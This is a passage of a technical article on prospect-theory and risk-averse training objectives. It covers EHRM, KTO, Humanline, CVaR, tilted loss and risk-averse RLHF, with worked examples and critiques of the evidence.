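Since "female" is the positive label, the equal-opportunity difference measures how much less often a model recognised non-white women as women than it did white women. The gap was 5.0 percentage points for ERM and 4.4 for EHRM. The two rows below the equal-opportunity difference also compare the groups, and values nearer zero are better. EHRM did slightly worse than ERM on the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals.

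The standard deviation of the equal-opportunity difference was about 0.026 for every method. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap between EHRM and ERM is about 0.012, twice the size of the gap. Each method would need roughly 140 runs for an improvement of 0.006 to equal two standard errors. The loss of accuracy is also within the noise, so the experiment does not establish that EHRM improves the equal-opportunity difference or lowers accuracy.

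EHRM also had the best means on two more fairness metrics that Leqi and colleagues list. These metrics add no independent evidence, because one is the equal-opportunity difference with its sign reversed and the other is the ratio of the two rates whose difference is the statistical parity difference.

### What the reviewers asked

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Leqi and colleagues, published three reviews of the submitted version. The reviewers liked the idea but doubted much of the argument for it. The area chair, summarizing their views, called the submission "a borderline paper". The published version answers some of the objections.

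All three reviewers asked why fairness should follow from human weighting. One pointed out that people are bad at producing random numbers, so a human habit is not necessarily a standard to aim for. Another accepted that EHRM avoids drastic losses but asked why those losses would belong to minority groups. Leqi and colleagues say what they expect and report some tests, but they give no argument that would settle the question. One is needed because their weights can reduce a disadvantaged group's influence. Suppose the group's losses cluster around the 70th percentile, which is worse than most people's but far from the worst. Each member gets a weight of about 0.64, so the group counts for less under EHRM than under ERM. Only groups with losses in the lowest or highest fifth gain influence, and the lowest fifth contains the people whom the model already serves best.

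Another objection was that Tversky and Kahneman studied gambles for money, while training uses surrogate losses such as cross-entropy, which engineers chose because they are smooth. One reviewer wrote, "What is missing in this paper is the 'human' in human risk minimization", and asked for evidence that training losses weighted in this way match what people value. Leqi and colleagues reply that a surrogate loss is usually an upper bound on the true loss, so an aversion to large surrogate losses carries over to the true loss.

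That reply is limited because when every error has the same true loss, only the error rate matters and human weighting adds nothing. In both classification experiments, EHRM's whole effect therefore comes from how the surrogate loss distinguishes between errors. Cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6 when the right label had a probability of 0.01, and 0.9 when it had 0.4. Both count as one error, and nobody has asked people whether the first feels five times as bad. In EHRM's favour, its weights depend only on rank, so for a binary classifier any smooth surrogate that orders the examples in the same way produces the same weights, though the gradients they multiply would still differ.

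The same reviewer suggested that CVaR could provide much of EHRM's intended benefit without the extra weight on good outcomes, which the reviewer worried might even cause unfairness. The published version compares the two only on the artificial data, where CVaR helped the minority more than EHRM did but also hurt the majority more. EHRM gives every example a weight of at least b, whereas CVaR with a small α discards most of the sample at each step. This is an argument for EHRM over CVaR alone, but not over a mixture of 30% average loss and 70% CVaR, which gives every example a weight of at least 0.3 and never favours an easy example over a harder one. The case for EHRM over such a mixture has to rest on how closely it matches human choices, which none of the experiments measured.

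One reviewer could not tell whether the method was supposed to imitate how people choose a model or how they make the individual predictions that affect people. Leqi and colleagues answer that the two are closely related, since ERM picks the model whose individual predictions are most accurate on average. But if each example is a different person, the loss distribution describes how losses differ between people, not a gamble that any of them faces. Someone who did not know which of those people they would be might weigh the losses as they would a gamble, but that is an ethical assumption, and the 1992 experiments provide no evidence for it.

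The reviewers also complained of small, noisy effects, missing baselines and a lack of significance tests. Leqi and colleagues added reweighing as a baseline, but the published table still has no significance tests.

### Later tests

Few people have followed up the method. In their survey, Holland and Tanabe credit Leqi and colleagues with the first attempt to learn with CPT risks. They describe the literature as "quite sparse" and note that the 2019 study was purely empirical. Later work, such as *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022), provided statistical guarantees for wider families of risk measures.

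The closest thing to a replication comes from Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*. They returned to gender prediction on UTKFace with a linear model and five random seeds. Instead of the cubic they used the 1992 curves and a reference point, which they set at a logistic loss of about 0.007 so that roughly 5% of losses fell below it. (Their formula applies the 1992 curve for gains to the losses above the reference point. This makes little difference: the worst 5% get a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.11.)

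They aimed to test a new optimisation algorithm against older ones, including stochastic gradient descent, which resembles the method that Leqi and colleagues used. The new algorithm reached a lower value of the objective (0.496 against 0.609) and raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. Most of the fairness metrics improved, but the equal-opportunity difference widened from −0.016 to −0.052, a change of about four standard errors.

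So the model that minimised human risk more successfully was less fair on the metric that had looked promising in 2019. This is weaker evidence against EHRM than it seems, because the 63% model had learned little: a classifier that always chose the more common gender would be right about 55% of the time. The 63% model may have treated the two groups alike because it classified neither accurately. Xiao and colleagues did not report an ERM model for this task, so their results show the effect of better optimisation but not whether human weighting improves on minimising average loss.

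A broader doubt is whether human preferences belong in the training loss at all. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) examines the common practice of giving more weight to classes whose errors people care more about. A classifier has to learn what distinguishes the classes, then use what it has learned to choose an answer. Class weights give it the right incentive for choosing, but they can reduce the value of further information and so weaken learning. In the paper's experiments, training on the unweighted loss and applying the human preferences afterwards did better, even when measured by the weighted objective.

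Those weights are assigned to classes, whereas EHRM assigns weights by rank, so the result does not apply directly to EHRM. It does suggest training several models by ERM and using human risk only to choose among them, a comparison that none of the 2019 experiments included. If that worked as well as EHRM, reweighting the gradients would be unnecessary.

CPT can also describe the people from whom a system learns. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses it this way for robots that infer what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours with uncertain results. The paper's model of a person includes the value function and reference point as well as the probability weights. Because the weighting applies to choices that people actually make, the method need not assume that they would feel about cross-entropy as they do about money.

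## Prospect theory in the fine-tuning of language models

Human risk uses CPT's weighting function but not its value function. In *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues instead built a training loss for language models from the value function and its reference point. They left out the weighting function because people never see the whole distribution of answers that a model might give. In 2025, two of them and a new co-author added it back in a second method, Humanline. Both methods do well on benchmarks, but much of their success may have little to do with how people see risk.

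### From ratings to a loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Fine-tuning makes good answers more likely in a model already trained on a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better answer from each of many pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. Both methods compare the model during training with an earlier copy, called the reference model, to limit how far it drifts.

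Each KTO training example is a prompt, one answer and a label that marks the answer as desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs up or thumbs down, so KTO does not need pairs of answers. These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces KTO simply as a way to use them.

To apply a value function, one needs an outcome to value. KTO's outcome for an answer y to a prompt x is

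r = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the probability under the new model and π_ref the probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of e^−60 and the new model gives it e^−48, then r = 12. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the new model itself would produce, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the value function, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 power curve, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). It is also S-shaped, but it runs from 0 to 1. The loss on one example is

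- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the answer is desirable
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is undesirable.

The number β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set the weight of each kind of example. The defaults are β = 0.1 and λ_D = λ_U = 1.

Suppose z₀ is 2. A desirable answer with r = 12 is 10 above the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. An undesirable answer with r = −3 is 5 below it, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.38. If the new model had made the undesirable answer more likely, with r = 12, the loss would be 0.73. At the start of training the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0 and every loss is 0.5.

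Sampling new answers to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a person's sense of what is normal would also be biased, towards answers they had recently rated.

They also give an intuition for the reference point: if the model raises a desirable answer's probability in a blunt way, z₀ rises with it, and no progress results. However, training treats z₀ as a constant. Each update therefore pushes desirable answers up and undesirable ones down, whatever z₀ is. The reference point changes only how hard the push is:

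λ × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))].

This is largest when r = z₀ and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared the trained models' answers with those in the fine-tuning data, using GPT-4 as the judge. When neither method followed a round of supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate good answers), KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

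They also hired people to judge 214 answers from each method. The judges preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's answer 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO's larger margin over DPO among human judges may reflect its focus on human utility. But the two margins differ by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5 if the judgements are independent.

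The more useful evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of the loss at a time. In these, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers, and tested on school maths problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
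| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, curve ln σ, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line ("risk-neutral") | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Removing the reference point lowers scores by about 4 points on each test, and replacing the S-shaped curve lowers them far more, which appears to be good support for prospect theory. But the table has no error bars, and the risk-neutral model's score collapsed only on BIG-Bench Hard. Its score there, 6.1, is lower than guessing would give on multiple-choice questions, which make up much of the test, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. It still beat DPO on GSM8K, and on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended answers, it won 10.3% of comparisons, against 12.5% for standard KTO and 7.8% for DPO.

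### How human the loss is

Default KTO lacks loss aversion, the best-known part of the value function, because its two λs are equal and the logistic curve is equally steep on both sides of the reference point. Even when the λs differ, they depend on an answer's label, whereas human loss aversion depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. A desirable answer can fall below z₀ during training, and KTO still gives it λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this mismatch and leave a better scheme to later work.

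Weighting undesirable answers twice as heavily as desirable ones is close to the median human loss aversion of 2.25, and it cut the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points. Doubling the weight on desirable answers also lowered the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried two milder ratios as well, and equal weights did best on both tests in the table, though three of the four unequal settings scored slightly higher on a programming benchmark. They generally advise giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which tends toward the opposite of loss aversion. They explain that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a developer who wants to prevent toxic output may need to weight undesirable examples more. That advice is sensible, but it means λ depends on the task rather than on how loss-averse people are.

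KTO's curve is also less human than its shape suggests, because its sensitivity fades much faster with distance from the reference point than people's does. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, moving from 110 to 120 above the reference point is worth 78% as much as moving from 10 to 20. On KTO's logistic curve with β = 0.1, it is worth only about 1/14,000 as much.

Another difficulty is that users don't experience the outcome r, which is computed from the ratio between two models' probabilities of producing an answer. They read the answer and like it or don't. The justification for using r comes from RLHF. When a model has reached the optimum of RLHF's objective, β × r equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, but a model still in training has not reached that optimum. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different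 from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

They also make the broader claim that successful methods such as DPO and PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, already belong to a family of "human-aware losses". A loss belongs to this family if it is, up to a constant, a weighted average of v(r − reference point), where v is any function that never decreases. This definition requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion. Because v can be a straight line, the risk-neutral version that scored 6.1 is also a human-aware loss.

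To test whether belonging to the family helps, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two methods in it (DPO and an offline form of PPO) with two outside it. The methods in the family did at least as well as the others at every model size, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods also differ in many other ways, and the researchers accept that the value of membership is hard to establish.

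### Bounded losses and wrong labels

A more mundane explanation for KTO's results is that its loss on any example stays between 0 and λ. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks a bad answer as desirable, and training on other examples has lowered r for that answer to −50. With z₀ = 2 and β = 0.1, the gradient of KTO's loss with respect to r is only 2% of its maximum, so the mistake has little effect. If KTO used DPO's loss curve instead, the gradient would be close to its maximum.

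Ethayarajh and colleagues offer both this explanation and the psychological one. Real feedback contains many errors, and KTO in effect ignores examples that contradict what the model has learned. It may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn, so the researchers expect DPO to do better when feedback is clean and consistent.

If KTO had used Tversky and Kahneman's human value function, the mislabelled answer would have kept most of its influence, because the slope of that power curve at 52 below the reference point is still 62% of the slope at 1 below it. The protection comes from the logistic curve, which KTO uses instead to keep training stable.

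The lack of a bound may also explain why the risk-neutral version did so badly. When the curve is a straight line, the loss falls by the same amount each time a bad answer becomes a thousand times less likely, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps pushing that answer's probability down. The experiment changed both the curve's shape and its bounds. Separating their effects would require a loss that is straight in the middle and flat at the ends.

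Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested such a loss, called the ramp, although they trained on pairs of answers and did not test KTO. They were studying wrong labels and made no appeal to psychology. Their sigmoid loss is the same curve as KTO's. In one experiment a network saw pairs of handwritten digits and learned to pick the larger, while the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random. Its accuracy on new pairs, in per cent, was:

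| Loss | No labels flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO's) | 89.8 | 58.3 |
| Straight line without limits | 77.7 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid (KTO's) | 91.2 | 68.8 |

The unlimited straight line did worst on unflipped labels and the ramp did best, so the benefit on this task came from the limits rather than the S-shape. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the sigmoid loss did slightly better than the ramp. On UltraFeedback, the model trained with it won 63.3% of comparisons with no labels flipped, against 61.2% for the ramp and 60.3% for DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 60.7%, 59.5% and 55.5%. The shape may therefore help a little in language models, but less than the limits do when many labels are wrong.

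Nishimori and colleagues trace the robustness to symmetry. The losses for a right label and a wrong label on the same example add up to a constant, which is 1 for the sigmoid. Suppose annotators flip a random fraction ε of labels, and ℓ is an example's loss under the correct label. The expected loss is then

(1 − ε) × ℓ + ε × (1 − ℓ) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × ℓ.

With 20% of labels wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.6ℓ, where ℓ is the expected loss with correct labels. The errors shrink the differences between models but don't change their order, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The same algebra works for KTO if z₀ stays fixed, both kinds of label are equally error-prone, and λ_D = λ_U. With loss aversion, an output's losses under the two labels no longer add up to a constant. So if KTO owes its results to this robustness, adding loss aversion would weaken KTO.

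Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about two answers, a KTO update with equal λs always moves the model's odds further towards the majority's choice. DPO can still leave the minority's choice more likely. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. DPO's optimal solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. If the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the DPO-trained model still gives B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's behaviour as an advantage, but they also warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

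### Humanline and the weighting function

KTO and DPO usually learn offline, from a fixed set of answers that other models or people may have written. In online training, the current model keeps writing new answers, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. This takes longer but usually works better. PPO and GRPO are two common online methods. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Both methods also compare the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) under the current model with its probability under a slightly older copy. If the ratio moves too far from 1, they limit further updates in that direction, which is called clipping.

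*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) proposed that online training works better than offline training because it is closer to human perception. It argued that if people overweight extreme outcomes, a model's value to them depends on the distribution of answers they perceive, so training should draw its examples from that distribution. Nobody can measure this distribution directly, but fresh answers from the current model should resemble it more closely than answers from a much better or worse model, and clipping reproduces some of the remaining perceptual distortion.

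They support the first step with a bound. If v never exceeds V in absolute value, and D is the KL divergence of the perceived distribution from the one used in training, the two distributions give utilities that differ by at most V × √(2D). This limits the error in an estimate of utility, but it does not show that training on the perceived distribution produces a model that people like better.

The link to clipping runs through rejection sampling, in which one draws from an available distribution and discards some draws to imitate another. For very small probabilities, the 1992 weighting curve is close to p^γ, where γ is a constant below 1. A power like this splits into a product over the tokens of an answer, so the sampler can decide token by token. It rejects a token when

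π/π_ref < M × B,

where M is an upper limit on the ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. With γ = 1 this is ordinary rejection sampling. With γ = 0.61, the 1992 median for gains, the average of B falls from 0.50 to 0.38, so the sampler rejects fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues approximate an answer's weight as p^γ, where p is the answer's probability, by assuming that the total probability of all better answers is negligible. That total must be negligible compared with p, which may be as small as e^−60 for a long answer. If the better answers together are more likely than the answer itself, its weight is proportional to p, by a factor that depends on its rank. The approximation ignores rank and in effect returns to the original prospect theory of 1979.

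They then prove that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a special case of a more general sampler, which rejects tokens whose ratio is too low or too high, with a separate random threshold for each side. As both parameters of the Beta distribution grow without limit, the thresholds become constant and the rule becomes "keep the token if its ratio is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε". The proof is sound, but it loses the connection to human perception, because people's γ is below 1, whereas the proof sends it to infinity and can produce any clipping range. The theorem shows that the family is flexible enough to contain clipping, which is much weaker than showing that clipping matches human perception.

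CPT also gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, while the sampler rejects the tokens with the most extreme ratios. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because many moderate token ratios can still give a long answer an extreme overall ratio, but the sampler only loosely resembles human weighting.

### What Humanline changes

The practical method makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO, KTO or GRPO:

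- Syncing: every k steps, after computing the loss but before updating the model, copy the current model's weights into the reference model.
- Clipping: limit each token's ratio to a range, by default 0.22 to 4.48, before it enters the loss.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on instruction-following data in this way. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrected for answer length because judges tend to favour long answers.

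| Win rate, corrected for length (%) | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| Offline with Humanline | 22.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Online | 22.5 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Online with Humanline | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained with plain offline methods, and Humanline closed that gap without any new answers from the model. With GRPO, Humanline took about twice as long as offline training but less than a sixth as long as online training. For KTO, however, closing the gap depended on correcting win rates for answer length. KTO with Humanline gave answers 15% shorter than plain offline KTO, and without the correction, KTO's win rate was 14.1% with plain offline training, 14.7% with Humanline and 19.5% with online training.

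The result also depends on where the offline answers come from. With a larger model, Gemma2-27B-Instruct, Humanline DPO reached a corrected win rate of 67.5% when trained on answers from a smaller Gemma model, about the same as the 66.5% for online training. With answers from Llama3-8B, it reached only 56.3%. Even with the Gemma answers, its uncorrected win rate was 61.4%, compared with 74.2% for online training. Liu and colleagues found that offline data worked worst when the starting model gave the answers a low average probability per token. They describe the match with online training as an empirical regularity that is not guaranteed.

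Liu and colleagues then tried mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Standard GRPO draws new samples at every step. When they instead drew 64 times as many samples every 64 steps, keeping the total the same, a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed significantly worse. With Humanline on the same schedule, it solved 59.3% of the test problems, matching the fully online version. Human perception of probability doesn't affect which answers count as good in this task. They suggest that human biases may still help because the model reasons in human language, but they don't report testing this.

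### Where the gain comes from

When Liu and colleagues removed each change in turn, they found that syncing provided most of the improvement. Without it, performance was as bad as with plain offline training. Clipping was still needed for the rest of the improvement. This is awkward for the theory, because clipping is the part that stands in for the weighting function. Liu and colleagues justify syncing with a different argument, that people judge a model against a standard that moves as the model improves.

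Copying the weights just after an update, as an earlier method did, gave worse results than copying them just before. Syncing at every step worked best for instruction-following but caused training to collapse in mathematics, where the sync interval k had to be between 12 and 24 steps. Human perception does not obviously explain these differences, which look more like matters of training stability.

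Syncing also changes the effect of the value function. If k = 1, the reference model is only one update behind, so r measures how much the last update changed an answer's probability. Unless that change was large, r stays near the middle of the logistic curve, where the curve is almost straight. The curvature that KTO borrowed from prospect theory should therefore have little effect in humanline KTO, which should also lose most of KTO's tendency to ignore mislabelled examples.

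Liu and colleagues also tested the sampler with its random thresholds, which is closer to the human curve than fixed clipping. It did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable. If the exact form of human weighting mattered, one would expect the sampler to have some advantage.

Some explanations for the gap between online and offline training don't involve psychology. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares how often a model keeps to a required output format under offline DPO and online GRPO. DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, while the probabilities of all other answers shift without supervision. DPO broke down when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak. GRPO kept the format every time, even without a penalty, because the model's own malformed outputs immediately lowered its reward.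 This explanation cannot be complete, however, because Humanline matched online training on some fixed datasets without ever scoring the model's own answers. Syncing and clipping may keep the unsupervised shifts small, which could be tested by measuring how much the probabilities of the other answers change.

Liu and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They state that prospect theory comes from experiments with money and may not extend to the output of language models. Measuring people's perception over so many possible outputs would be intractable, so they assumed that the weighting curve keeps its shape. KTO's value function rests on a similar assumption, but a first test of it would be easier. Researchers could ask people how heavily they weigh a bad answer relative to a good one, then see whether a loss with that ratio trains a model they prefer.

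## The case for weighting only the worst outcomes

Ethayarajh and his co-authors took several ideas from prospect theory and changed most of them to make training work. A simpler proposal takes from human psychology only the idea that a rare, large loss matters more than its share of the average. On this view, a developer should leave out people's other habits, such as giving lucky outcomes extra weight and gambling when a large loss is likely. Holland and Tanabe point out that a model that minimises average loss may still do terribly in a rare catastrophe, or once the data change after training.

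### Four requirements for a risk measure

Anyone who replaces the average needs a way to tell a reasonable replacement from an arbitrary one. Holland and Tanabe credit Artzner and colleagues with the most influential answer, a set of axioms for financial risk. A measure that satisfies them is "coherent". Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, list four:

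- Monotonicity: if model A never loses more than model B on any example, A's risk is no higher than B's. Without this, training could reject a model that is at least as good everywhere. The mean plus five standard deviations fails here, because it ranks M1 below a model that always loses 100.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed loss to every outcome raises the risk by the same amount. This keeps risk in the same units as loss.
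- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, so the ranking of models doesn't depend on whether losses are in dollars or cents.
- Sub-additivity: the risk of two losses taken together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. Without this, someone could make a risk look smaller by splitting it up.

Value-at-risk is not sub-additive, meaning that the value-at-risk of a total loss can exceed the sum of the individual values-at-risk. Suppose two independent models each have M1's losses. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of 0, but the chance that neither fails is only 90.25%, so their total loss has a value-at-risk of 100. CVaR over the worst 5% is 100 for each model and 105 for the total, well below the two models' combined 200.

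The axioms also help with optimisation. Positive homogeneity and sub-additivity together make a measure convex. If each example's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, as in linear or logistic regression, a coherent measure of those losses is convex too, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Neural networks have no such guarantee under any of these objectives, including the average.

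### Weights that never fall

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of ranked losses in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. Expected loss is a spectral measure with equal weights. CVaR is another, with a weight of 1/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere.

Fixed rank weights satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity if they average 1 and none is negative. Sub-additivity also requires that the weights never fall as losses get worse. CVaR is sub-additive because, over the tenth of cases in which the total of two losses is largest, neither loss can average more than it does over its own worst tenth. The CVaR of the total therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two CVaRs. Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs with different values of α, so it is sub-additive too.

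The human risk of a whole system can exceed the sum of the human risks of its parts, because the weights fall before they rise. Suppose a service has two components and faces four equally likely situations. The first component loses nothing in situation 1, the second loses nothing in situation 2, and each loses 10 in every other situation. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the luckiest quarter of cases gets 38% of the weight, so each component has a human risk of 6.2. The whole service loses 10 in two situations and 20 in the other two, and its human risk is 15. A developer who assessed the components separately and added the results would get 12.4, and so would underestimate the risk of the service.

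Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that the full CPT value also usually violates translation invariance. For example, with the 1992 median parameters, M1 is as bad as a sure loss of 8.3. If both of its outcomes get worse by 100, the equivalent sure loss rises to 110.7 instead of the 108.3 that translation invariance would require, because the value function is less curved that far from the reference point.

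A developer who trusts people's judgement about disasters but not about windfalls could keep only the half of the human curve that covers worse-than-median outcomes. The cubic's weight is 0.3 for the median example and rises to 2.4 for the worst. The developer would give every example better than the median a weight of 0.3 too, then divide all the weights by 0.65 so that they average 1 again. This gives a spectral measure with weights from 0.46 to 3.7. M1's risk under this measure is about 17, up from 11 under the original curve, because the weight taken from the examples with the lowest losses has gone to all the others.

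### Finding the tail during training

CVaR seems to require sorting the losses to find the worst fraction α before averaging them. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that does both at once:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[(L − η)₊]/α.

Here L is the loss, η is a trial threshold, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't.

If η rises slightly, the first term rises by the same amount, and the second falls by that amount times P(L > η)/α, since the excess shrinks for every outcome above the threshold. Raising η therefore lowers the total while more than a fraction α of outcomes lie above η and increases it once fewer do, so the total is smallest when η cuts off the worst fraction α. The second term is then the tail's average excess over η, and adding η gives the tail's average loss.

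For M1 with α = 0.1 and η between 0 and 100, the expression is

η + 0.05 × (100 − η)/0.1 = 50 + 0.5η.

This is smallest at η = 0, where it equals 50. For η below 0, it is 50 − 9η, which is larger than 50. So the CVaR is 50, as before.

With this formula, a developer can adjust η and the model's parameters together with ordinary gradient steps. Examples with losses below η add nothing to the model's gradient, and those above it are weighted by 1/α. The threshold η rises when more than a fraction α of the batch's losses exceed it and falls when fewer do. A small batch contains few tail examples, which makes the estimates less reliable.

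### The worst nearby distribution

CVaR is also an expected loss, but under a different distribution of data. Suppose an adversary can change how often each example occurs, but cannot make any example more than 1/α times as common as it was. To raise the expected loss as far as possible, the adversary gives the worst examples the maximum weight until the total probability reaches 1. This happens when exactly the worst fraction α has received that weight, so the highest expected loss the adversary can achieve is the CVaR.

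For M1 with α = 0.1, the adversary can make failures ten times as common, which raises their probability from 5% to 50% and the expected loss to 50.

Minimising CVaR is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set around the observed one. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Someone who believes in minimising expected loss can therefore still use a coherent measure if they doubt that the training data show the right distribution.

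This gives the case for CVaR a guarantee that the fairness argument for human risk lacked. If a group makes up at least a tenth of the population, restricting the data to that group makes its members at most ten times as common, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR over the worst tenth. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group or even that it exists. But the bound may be loose, since the worst tenth can include difficult cases from every group, and some of them may be mislabelled. The adversary can only reweight situations that already occur in the data, so a low CVaR doesn't protect against new ones.

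### The tilted loss

CVaR has a sharp cut-off, with full weight on one side and none on the other. The paper *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* uses a smooth alternative:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln E[exp(tL)].

When t is positive, larger losses count for more, and as t grows the tilted loss approaches the largest possible loss. When t is negative, larger losses count for less, which can help if they come from bad data. As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the average. For M1, it takes these values:

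| t | −0.1 | −0.01 | close to 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted loss | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5 | 8.2 | 42 | 70 |

Each example's weight in the gradient is proportional to exp(tL). At t = 0.01, each of M1's failures has 2.7 times the weight of each of its successes, and no example has zero weight.

The tilted loss with positive t is compatible with expected utility. Minimizing it selects the same model as minimizing the average of exp(tL), so tilting amounts to rescoring each loss and then averaging, as a defender of the independence axiom would recommend. But the tilted loss isn't positively homogeneous. If all of M1's losses double, its tilted loss at t = 0.01 rises from 8.2 to 27.7, so a developer who changes the scale of the loss has to choose t again.

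The tilted loss also has an adversarial interpretation, in which a penalty replaces the fixed limit on how far the adversary can move from the observed distribution. The penalty equals the KL divergence from the observed distribution, divided by t. For M1 at t = 0.01, the adversary's best choice is to raise the failure rate from 5% to 12.5%.

### Risk-averse RLHF

Language models can produce rare outputs that are much worse than their usual ones. Limiting the average harmfulness of a model's answers can leave these in place, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) instead applies CVaR to RLHF. The worst outcomes here are those with the lowest rewards, so training tries to raise the average of those rewards.

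Their method changes one step of ordinary RLHF. In each iteration, the model answers a batch of 128 prompts, and a reward model scores the answers. The update then uses only the answers with the lowest rewards. If this filter applied from the start, the model might see too few good answers to learn from them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and use the whole batch for the first 30 iterations. They then gradually shrink the selection to 40% of the batch in one task and 20% in another, reaching those sizes only after 95% of the iterations.

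The lowest rewards come from the whole batch, so the tail mixes unlucky answers with answers to difficult prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes risk-averse RLHF differently, as maximising the average reward of the worst answers to each prompt. In the toxicity tasks, 30% of the training prompts came from toxic text, so a 20% tail could consist entirely of answers to those prompts, even if the model sometimes gave moderately bad answers to harmless ones. Taking a separate tail for each prompt would include the bad answers to harmless prompts too.

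Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. The model had to complete film reviews positively, and Wikipedia comments and web text without toxic language. The scores below are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts.

| Score on the worst prompts (higher is better) | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
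| Wikipedia comments, non-toxicity | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, non-toxicity | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse RLHF's gains over RLHF are at least five standard errors on the toxicity tasks but only about two on film reviews, with three training runs per method. It also beat Quark, a method for unlearning unwanted behaviour, on all three tasks, although the Quark models were more than six times as large.

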